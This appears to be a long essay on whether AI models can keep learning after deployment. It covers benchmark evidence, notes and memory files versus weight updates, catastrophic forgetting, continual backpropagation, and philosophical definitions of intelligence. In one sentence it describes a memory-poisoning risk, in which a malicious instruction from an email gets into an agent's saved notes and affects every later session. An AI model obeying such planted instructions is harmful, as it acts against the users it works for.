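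An agent's best score so far can never go down, so it would rise with time even if the agent were only guessing. To check for this, the team ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each totaling 12 hours. It either worked continuously or made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept the best. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1.

This shows that luck can't explain all of the improvement. But some of the difference may come from accumulated work rather than learning. A builder who works on one wall for twelve hours will have a higher wall than one who starts again every two hours, even if neither gets any better at laying bricks.

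The same point explains most of the conflict with EBR-bench. In EdgeBench, an agent's progress is stored in the thing it is making. If it fixes a fault in a program, the fault stays fixed even if the agent forgets how it did it, and the agent can undo a change that makes things worse. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning, and the model carries over only the lessons it has learned. It has to work out why it lost, write this down in a useful form and then act on it in a game that unfolds differently.

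An EdgeBench agent also gets feedback faster. It may receive hundreds of scores in a day, often with a diagnosis, whereas a board game player finds out only slowly whether her deck was any good. Models have also trained heavily on programming, science and mathematics, which make up much of EdgeBench. The nursery owner's product would have to tune the program that opens the vents, which is like an EdgeBench task, and grow a better crop next season, which is like the board game.

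EdgeBench therefore counts only modestly against the non-adaptive label. Its best evidence on learning compares models on 18 tasks where they all did about equally badly at first. On those tasks, the best models' two-hour gains grew eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions were improvements, though newer models didn't consistently submit more often. With models improving this quickly, it isn't surprising that the July result on EBR-bench was out of date by October.

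### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence about novelty. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 160 years. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when something pushes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

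Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have retrieved them from its training data. Models can therefore do more than repeat or lightly edit what they have stored. In 2024, Chollet suspected that Gemini had translated a rare language by using a familiar template. Such a template could plausibly exist for translation, but it is hard to see what ready-made template would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

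But a model can produce a new answer while doing a familiar kind of task. Developers have worked hard to make models good at proving theorems. The rules of proof don't change, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Mathematics therefore meets both conditions in the January report: good knowledge coverage and a way to check answers. The report even predicted that AI would produce new scientific knowledge in fields like this, although it described machines that adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction.

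A system that doesn't learn quickly can achieve much more when its attempts can be checked reliably. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 at some problem succeeds. A company that runs 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a perfect checker will identify it. A nursery that harvests two crops a year would need 15,000 years to make as many attempts. The proofs of 2026 surely required much more than repeated guessing, but they came from a field where little is lost when an attempt fails and a success is unmistakable.

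The proofs are therefore very strong evidence of skill and originality within a subject, but weak evidence about whether a model can learn a job it wasn't trained for, such as editing Dwarkesh Patel's videos.

### Ordinary work

Few jobs have an automatic checker, and the person giving the instructions often can't say exactly what she wants. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One of those two is the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

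This is a reason not to read too much into the games, but it doesn't prove that the models can't adapt. Employees have had time to learn what their colleagues expect, and a model might fall short because it has poor judgment or lacks background, not because it learns slowly. To test adaptation, researchers could keep a model in the job for some months, correct its mistakes as a manager would, and compare how much correction its first and fiftieth reports needed.

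## Whether lasting learning needs a changing model

Continual learning requires a model to retain what it learns, for example over months in one job. A model with frozen weights can solve a new puzzle today and have to start from nothing tomorrow, unless something outside the weights preserves the solution. A system could keep what it learns in its input, in written notes or in its weights.

### Input, notes and weights

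Suppose the greenhouse product learns on Monday that the north vent sticks in damp weather. The simplest way to retain this is to leave Monday's whole record in the model's input, so the model can later use details that seemed unimportant at the time. But the input has a maximum length, and the model must reprocess the record with every request. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens, so a record of 500,000 tokens would add $5 to each request, before any discount for repeated text.

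The model could instead save a note about the vent in a file. At the same rate, a page of 1,000 tokens costs about a cent to read. The nursery owner can check the note, correct it or copy it to a second greenhouse. A skill file is a longer note that holds a procedure, a checklist or a working program, which the agent loads before it starts a certain kind of task.

Notes fail in more ways than a full record does. The model has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter, and it may get the lesson wrong. For example, the vent may have stuck because of a weak motor. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) points out that the record of one task can't establish that a lesson is correct, general or current, so its software checks notes against the environment before saving them. Even correct notes are useless if the model doesn't find them. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that when the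 input has limited room, old and new experiences compete for it. Notes are also a security risk, as Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) warn in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. If text from outside can get into the notes, a malicious instruction in one email can affect every later session.

Developers could also train the weights on Monday's experience. The lesson would take up no room in the input, and the model might handle vents better in general. But the company would have to pay for the training, store the changes for each customer and test the model again. Nobody could easily read or delete the lesson in the weights. Training on something new can also damage what the model learned earlier.

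### How a new task damages an old one

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of skill at an old task after a network trains on a new one. A model with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model predicts how many litres of water a plant needs:

litres = *a* × sunshine + *b* × heat

The model first trains on a hot greenhouse, where sunshine and heat are both 1 and each plant needs 4 litres. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally until *a* and *b* are 2. Then it trains on a cool greenhouse, where sunshine is 1, heat is 0 and each plant needs 1 litre. Heat plays no part in this prediction, so training changes only *a*, which falls from 2 to 1. The model now predicts the right amount for the cool greenhouse, but it predicts 3 litres for each plant in the hot one, which still needs 4.

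The model could have done both tasks, since *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 gets both right. Training didn't find that solution because the second round didn't penalise mistakes in the hot greenhouse. Mixing the old examples with the new ones would fix this, but the company would have to keep the old data and train on it again each time it updates the model. When there is a lot of new data, the usual practice is to discard the network and train a new one on everything, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

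### How a network stops learning

A network that keeps training can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They gave a network thousands of small tasks, one after another. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so any decline in performance had to come from the network.

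On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions. With some settings, it did worse than the linear network.

The same thing happened in a simulation of an ant-like robot learning to walk. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, and after the first change a standard learning program did worse and worse. Its performance eventually collapsed even when the friction stayed the same. Many units in its networks had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become too similar to each other to be useful.

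### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to a mistake. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of units that contribute little. It works as follows:

1. Give the network small random weights, as usual, and set every hidden unit's age and utility to zero.
2. Show the network an example, measure its error and adjust the weights in the ordinary way.
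3. Add one to each unit's age and update its utility, which is a running average of how strongly it affects the next layer.
4. Work out how many units are due for replacement, as a tiny fraction of those old enough to be eligible, and add this to a running total.
5. When the total passes one, replace the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtract one from the total. The new unit gets random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and an age and utility of zero.

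The utility formula is:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

If a unit's output is 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.4, its contribution at this step is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its old utility was 0.1, its new utility is 0.102.

A new unit can't disturb the network's predictions at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility is zero for the same reason, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates to give it time to become useful. The algorithm replaces units slowly. In one experiment, it replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

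Continual backpropagation prevented the decline on the picture tasks and, with a mild penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the robot. In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five added at a time. Ordinary continued training left it 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. Simpler remedies also helped. On the picture tasks, a penalty on large weights alone kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

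None of these networks was a language model. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. Sutton and Khurram Javed's company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, but it has not done so as of 2026. So the method has solved a real problem in fairly small networks, but there is no good evidence yet that it would keep a large language model learning for years.

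It also isn't clear that the algorithm helps with forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, but the 2024 experiments don't test this. The object-recognition network kept training on the old objects along with the new ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. The test with pairs of pictures measured performance only on the current task.

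The replacement rule might even cause some forgetting. A unit that responds only to frost is inactive all summer, and 500 updates of inactivity reduce its utility to below 1% of what it was. The algorithm could then replace it before winter. Preventing this would require a way to recognise units that are rarely needed but important.

Loss of plasticity may also matter less than forgetting for a commercial model, because forgetting can happen with the first update. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not appear at all over a small number of tasks, and a company that updated its model every month would do so only 12 times a year.

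### What the laboratories released

The features that leading laboratories released in 2026 mostly avoid both problems by storing experience outside the weights. In April Anthropic added memory to Managed Agents, its service for running agents built on Claude. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents store what they learn as files, which several agents can share. A log records which session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version.

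Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a feature the company added in May. A scheduled process reads through past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful routines, and reorganises the memory files. Developers can let it change the files automatically or approve each change.

Dwarkesh Patel had predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026. Rakuten, a Japanese customer of Anthropic, does call the memory feature "continuous learning" and reports 97% fewer errors on the first attempt. Harvey, which makes legal software, says its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. These are customers' own results on product pages, without enough detail to show how much ordinary instructions would have achieved.

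OpenAI has a feature of the same name in ChatGPT, which is meant to carry useful facts into later chats, follow the user's preferences and detect when a fact goes out of date. The Decoder reports that its success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026, and its score for staying up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. This is useful, but remembering facts about a customer, such as that she is vegetarian, falls far short of learning to do her job.

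### Do notes make agents better?

*CLIN* (2023) describes an agent with a frozen model that kept notes on the lessons it learned from simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant. The notes raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks, and further updates to the notes raised its scores again.

Later tests separate three things that a single score can obscure. Plasticity is how much an agent improves on its current task, stability is how well it keeps earlier skills, and generalization is whether its experience helps with tasks outside the practice sequence.

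Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) test these in *AGENTCL* with two passes through a sequence of tasks and a separate set of held-out tasks. They built some sequences so that later tasks could reuse earlier work. For example, an agent might write a program to read sensor logs and later need it to find a faulty vent. Other sequences had no guaranteed overlap. Memory designs differed clearly in plasticity on the sequences with reusable work. On the other sequences and the held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. Memory therefore seems most useful when new tasks resemble earlier ones.

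*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from experience in six areas, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have unhelpful names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that works out the naming scheme can reuse it until the names change halfway through the task.

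The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience. Their measure is:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 4 out of 10 without experience and 6 with it has a gain of 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. This prevents a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it starts well. The simplest method, leaving the full history in the input, worked better for two of the three models below than having the model keep its own notes.

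| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple histories beat dedicated memory systems. This is broadly right, but Mem0 was an exception. It extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and it gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, the same as the full history within the margin of error. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most and gained only 8.6%. Each task also had only tens of problems, which favours full histories. After a year in a greenhouse, the full history would no longer fit in the model's context window.

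Sonnet's notes made its learning the most stable when conditions changed, but it took in new information more slowly. A common failure was for an agent to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that its answers were wrong. These models were from the first half of 2026, and on Epoch AI's board game, models gained far more from practice in October than in July.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a series of half-hour machine learning problems. Agents either kept their conversation and files from one problem to the next or started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents with earlier experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

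Much of the early lead may come from starting faster. The score counts as zero until an agent submits a working solution, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so 9.2 minutes sooner when it had its old files. If its solution was worth 80 points, that head start alone would add about 25 points to its average over the half hour, more than the 21.3 it gained. Starting faster is still useful, but it is weaker evidence of learning than the same gain in final quality would be.

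*ContinualSkillBench* also finds that working through related tasks in order usually helps, though how much it helps varies a lot between models and subjects. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which grades simulated office work against 16,125 criteria, concludes that continual learning is still a key challenge for agents' software.

### Skills that fit only the practice tasks

An agent that rewrites its own skill files can overfit, learning details of its practice tasks that don't hold elsewhere. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured this in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* with six existing methods on six sets of tasks. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved scores on the practice tasks. Of those 21, only 5 kept the whole improvement on new tasks of the same kind, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

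One skill told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. After a failure, the method changed the instruction to "always create" the file. Practice scores rose by 5 points, but scores on new tasks fell by 5. The same problem could arise if the agent noted that the north vent sticks and then turned that note into a rule to open every vent by hand.

Piao and colleagues got better results by keeping only a guide to writing skills. The agent writes a new skill for each task and then throws it away. This method scored highest on all six sets, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points, but it also let the agent check its work and try again, which the other methods did not. Throwing away each skill is a good way to keep details of one job out of the next. But the nursery owner wants the product to remember her vent, so she would need a separate file for facts about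 her greenhouse.

These results come from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and a stronger model might write better skills. But the test was fairly easy. The new tasks were of the same kind as the practice tasks, so a skill that failed on them failed at local generalization.

### The case for notes

Nearly everyone agrees that notes are useful, but people disagree about whether a frozen model with good notes could become an expert in something it knew very little about when it was released.

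The best argument that lasting learning could work without changing the model is that frozen weights can contain a general ability to learn, as the regression experiments and GPT-6 Astra's games showed. Better models also make better use of notes. When Anthropic had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game, access to saved notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8. If this continues, developers could solve most of the problem by training models that use notes better, without training a model on each customer's experience.

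Patel has asked whether a model could learn a job from a record of an employee's first six months. If the record grew by 10,000 tokens an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, six months of full-time work would come to about 10 million tokens. Reading it all would cost around $100 per request at Fable 5's launch price, so for now the model would have to work from a summary. Lower prices and higher input limits would make this less of an obstacle.

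Those who disagree reply that reading about a job isn't the same as having learned it. Xu and colleagues compare an agent's notes to a diary, which helps only if its owner thinks to look in it. They also cite research in which beginners sorted physics problems by appearance, such as whether a problem involved a slope, while experts sorted them by principle, such as conservation of energy. The experts had reorganised what they knew. Xu and colleagues think an agent that only adds notes never does this, so it begins each session still a beginner, however many notes it has.

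This claim is too strong when applied to the whole system. A note can state a principle as well as an example, and a model that reads "sort these problems by what is conserved" may start doing so. It is still unclear how often a model can discover and use such principles in a subject its training barely covered.

### The case for changing weights

Sutton and Javed are the best-known advocates of changing a model's weights, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also holds that deep new competence requires it. Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" is redundant, because people and animals don't finish learning before they use what they've learned. His and Javed's big world hypothesis is a reason to keep learning, but it doesn't show that what is learned must be stored in the weights, because a model can also update a file of notes.

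Xu and colleagues offer a more specific argument, about combinations. Suppose the nursery grows 100 kinds of plant, and the product has to know which pairs can share a bench. There are 4,950 pairs. The product has notes on the pairs it has tried, and for the others it guesses correctly half the time. To be right about 90% of all pairs, it needs notes on at least 80% of them, or 3,960. In general:

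notes needed ≥ (target − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*) × number of pairs

Here *α* is the frozen model's best accuracy on pairs that aren't in its notes. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of plants, so doubling the plants requires about four times as many notes. Training the weights could take far fewer examples if the answers follow a simple rule, such as that plants can share a bench when they need similar humidity.

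The proof is sound, but the result depends on *α*. If the frozen model infers the humidity rule from its notes, it can apply the rule to new pairs, *α* rises above 90% and the advantage of training disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument is therefore strongest for subjects in which the model can't infer the rule from its input, such as specialist practice that developed after the model was trained.

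The experiments Xu and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, especially on new types of question. In another, fine-tuning and examples in the input generalized about equally well, and in a third, retrieval worked particularly well for adding facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the two approaches on leading models with equal computing. *Continual Learning Bench* doesn't compare them either, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights.

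In a fair comparison, two copies of a leading model would spend six months in the same unfamiliar job, with the same total budget. One would only keep notes, and the other would keep notes and train on its experience. Researchers would then test both on new problems from that job and on their old skills, since forgetting how to program, for example, would be a serious loss even for a copy that had learned the job.

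Xu and colleagues recommend using notes for everyday work and a separately controlled process to train the weights on lessons worth keeping permanently. This would limit how often the weights change, and so how often forgetting can occur. But someone or something has to choose the lessons, and a mistaken rule is much harder to remove from the weights than from a file.

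## Whether a broad system that cannot adapt would be intelligent

Suppose the company never finds a good way to make its models keep learning, and instead goes on adding jobs they can do. After some decades the product does a million jobs as well as the best people, but it can't learn another. People could agree on all this and still disagree about whether the product is intelligent. Philosophers were arguing about similar machines long before anyone could build one.

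### Descartes and the universal instrument

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and behaved as much like people as possible, and gave two tests for telling them apart from us. First, a machine might cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge.

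Descartes thought reason was a "universal instrument", usable on any occasion, while a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible", meaning practically impossible, for one machine to have enough arrangements to cope with everything in life. A system that joins separate networks, one for each job, is close to the kind of machine he described.

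Language models now pass the first test easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats this ability, in something we know to be a machine, as evidence that there can be thinking machines. But the product still fails the second test, because it can't do a job that isn't on its list.

Descartes also denied that excellent performances, however many, are evidence of reason. Some animals outdo us at certain tasks, but he argued that if reason explained this, they would have more of it than we have and would beat us at everything. He took their uneven performance as a sign that they have no reason at all, just as a clock has none though it measures time more exactly than we do.

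That conclusion is too strong, because people's abilities are uneven too. The claim about parts also doesn't hold for all machines. In the regression experiment, a network with fixed weights solved new tasks because one arrangement of its parts carried out a general procedure. The argument applies best to machines that need a separate arrangement of parts for every task.

### Block's talking table

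In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that he argued would pass without being intelligent.

Programmers list every exchange that two people could type in an hour. They record on tape the ones in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

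Block's machine gives a sensible answer to anything the judge might say, yet he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

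Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Both games are brilliant, but we learn nothing about Jones's own chess ability from either. Block doesn't think all machines are like this. If engineers build general ways of learning and solving problems into a machine, its intelligence is its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents.

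One objection was that a machine with last year's tape couldn't discuss this week's news. Block replied that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could record new conversations from time to time. Like new recordings, the company's greenhouse update makes the product more useful without changing how it works.

But the product differs from Block's machine in two ways. First, the nursery owner can expose the product by asking it to grow tomatoes, whereas no question exposes Block's machine, because its tape covers everything a judge could say. Second, the product's driving network may work out where a cyclist is going from general regularities in how cyclists move, which is much richer than looking up a stored reply.

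Block admits he can't say exactly how rich the processing has to be. He suggests that it may involve abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he doesn't require lasting learning. He considers beings who can't erase anything from memory and run out of room after two centuries, and says they could still be intelligent until then. His argument therefore rules out intelligence in a system made of tables but leaves open whether one made of good networks would be intelligent.

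### The size of the table

Block estimated the number of recorded conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. A tree that stores one reply to each remark avoids a lot of repetition, but it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types half of the sentences.

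The numbers are even larger for pictures. A screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁴⁹³², possible screens. Storing one screen takes only two kilobytes, but a table with an entry for every screen would need more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ universes, even if each entry were a single bit and each universe held 10¹²⁰ bits.

However, nearly all of those screens are random noise that no game would ever show. Suppose a game has a square that can take 400 positions and eight colours, and a gate that is open or shut. It has 6,400 states, and a table with an entry for each would fit on any phone. Memorising a known game can be easy, but the developers don't know which game is coming, so they can't tell which 6,400 entries to write.

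Similarly, if the greenhouse controller has three readings with 100 possible values each, a table of the right responses has a million entries. If the right response depends on all three readings from each of the past 24 hours, the table has 10¹⁴⁴ entries, more than the universe could hold. A rule such as "open the vents if the humidity has been high for six hours" covers a vast number of those entries in one line.

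### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, grants that Block is right in principle but argues that the point makes no practical difference. He assumes, generously, that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so a table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Any machine that can converse for longer must use a more compact method than memorising.

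In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time signals take to cross the machine, which lowers the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could converse for 5.6 seconds. Better hardware hardly helps, because each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times bigger.

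A judge can try only a few conversations, so Shieber adds a statistical argument. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. If judges pick 1,000 at random, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of those is about 1 in 10²⁷. A modest number of tests can therefore show general ability, but only over the range the judges sample from. If the company tests its product on jobs drawn from its own list, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the product could handle the greenhouse.

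Block had already answered that his machine only needs to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, a conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if the machine is physically impossible to build. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would leave room for the tape.

Both seem right, because they are arguing about different things. Block's machine is a good objection to a definition of intelligence, but it gives us little reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that has talked sensibly for an hour, since we know the real one doesn't use such a lookup table.

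*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that some philosophers go further and argue that we would have to suppose a program represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason to explain how it could be small and still converse well. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but takes no position on whether a program has a mind because it is compact.

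Being compact doesn't show that a trained system can learn. The regression networks trained on too few tasks were compact, yet they did badly on new tasks. So a system too compact to be Block's machine could still be broad and unable to adapt.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the toaster remark. He imagines a program that models a human mind well enough to converse. An automatic procedure could work out the program's reply to every possible input and store the replies in a table, without a programmer writing any of them. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the program, and he sees no reason to deny it whatever intelligence the program had.

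This is a fair reply to the claim that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers, but it is less convincing about the table. A book of logarithms gives the same answers as the calculations behind it without calculating anything. Block makes a better point in a footnote, where he says the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because looking up a reply is such elementary processing.

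### Legg and Hutter's score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, don't mind how a system produces its behaviour. They write that they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided it achieves goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent, a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Each *μ* is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

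For example, if there are only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the third and none in the others scores about 0.001. An agent that gets half the reward in each environment scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score.

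The formula has no term for learning, but an agent can still learn because its actions can depend on its history. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, an agent that always guesses one is right on 18% of the tosses, while an agent that counts the results and switches to two is soon right on 81%. The second agent's rule for choosing a guess stays the same throughout, as do the weights of a model that learns in context.

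A third agent, whose builders knew about the bent coins, guesses two from the start and wins slightly more than the learner. In any single environment, built-in knowledge is at least as good as learning. But this agent is right only 25% of the time with fair coins. The full sum includes environments that look identical at first but reward opposite actions, so no fixed response can do well in all of them. An agent has to respond to its history to score high, although its score depends only on its results, not on whether it learned.

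The product would score very poorly. If the shortest description of a job takes 1,000 bits, the job's weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a million such jobs have a combined weight of only about 10⁻²⁹⁵. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learner that records the average reward that followed each action and usually repeats the best one. They rank it above Deep Blue because it earns some reward in a great many simple environments, and it would almost certainly outrank the product too.

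That result is odd, since nobody would use the simple learner for any practical task. It arises because Legg and Hutter give so much weight to simple environments, a choice they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

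The ranking also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure the descriptions. Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent ones. A language with a short command for each of the company's million jobs would give those jobs far more weight. As with Chollet's measure, testers could only approximate the score. The formula is more useful for explaining why wide success requires learning than for ranking real products.

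### Wang's definition

In a 1995 formulation that Legg and Hutter quote, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when it doesn't determine what the system should do, and resources are insufficient when the system lacks the time or memory to consider everything.

On this definition, Block's machine isn't intelligent, even though it never makes a mistake, because its tape always holds a suitable reply and so its knowledge is never insufficient. The product is in a similar position with the jobs on its list, to the extent that the company has prepared it for them. In the greenhouse its knowledge is insufficient, and it fails to adapt. A trainee who kills half the tomatoes in her first month but few in her second would show more intelligence, in Wang's sense, than the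 product does, no matter how many jobs it does perfectly.

Legg and Hutter object to the condition that resources be limited. They argue that it adds nothing if all real systems have limited resources. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, they say, it would be odd to deny that the astonishing machines it made possible were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't think a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

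The rat is a good argument against ranking systems by efficiency, but Wang sets a condition rather than a ranking. The objection also doesn't address the part about knowledge, which is the part that counts against the product. Legg and Hutter come close to that part themselves when they discuss whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They say that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience and not of intelligence. By that reasoning, the product's immediate solutions would be evidence of its enormous experience rather than its intelligence.

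### The general factor

Psychologists have a reason to treat intelligence as one thing, because people who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of language, spatial thinking and pattern recognition. Charles Spearman called this tendency the general factor, or *g*. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. In these terms, the product has a huge amount of crystallized intelligence and almost no fluid intelligence.

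A human intelligence test can use a few dozen questions to estimate a much broader ability because people's scores on different mental tasks are correlated. But as Legg and Hutter point out, this assumes that the person taking the test isn't a collection of special programs for answering test questions. A machine could be such a collection, and it might get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else.

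The general factor also describes differences within a population, so a single product can't have one. Researchers have to compare many AI systems to find it, and those systems' scores can correlate just because some companies spend more than others. Suppose three companies spend $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion, and each divides its money evenly between separate networks for law and for welding. Their products might score 40, 60 and 80 in law and 45, 65 and 85 in welding. The scores would correlate perfectly, even though the two networks in each product share only a budget.

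Transfer experiments are better evidence than correlations because researchers train one skill and see how the others change. The patchy transfer in the reinforcement learning studies looks more like overlap between particular skills than one ability behind them all, though larger models may differ.

A single model's abilities are also uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a proposal by 33 researchers to test AI against a standard theory of human abilities. The researchers found that models were strong in areas that require a lot of knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories. This is still consistent with a general factor, because models that are better at mathematics could also be better at remembering, even if all models remember poorly.

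To separate shared ability from shared investment, researchers could test models with similar training costs on secret tasks that no developer had prepared for. If the models that did best on one task also did best on the others, money and preparation would be poor explanations. Epoch AI's general index can't separate the two on its own, because developers know most public benchmarks and can work on all of them at once.

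### What the word changes

| Account | What counts | Is the product intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky's 1968 definition | Doing what takes intelligence in people | Yes |
| Descartes | Reason that works on every occasion | No |
| Block | How the system produces its behaviour | No if it uses tables, otherwise open |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Hardly at all |
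| Wang | Adapting when knowledge and resources fall short | No |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Hardly at all |
| Cattell | Fluid and crystallized intelligence | Crystallized yes, fluid no |

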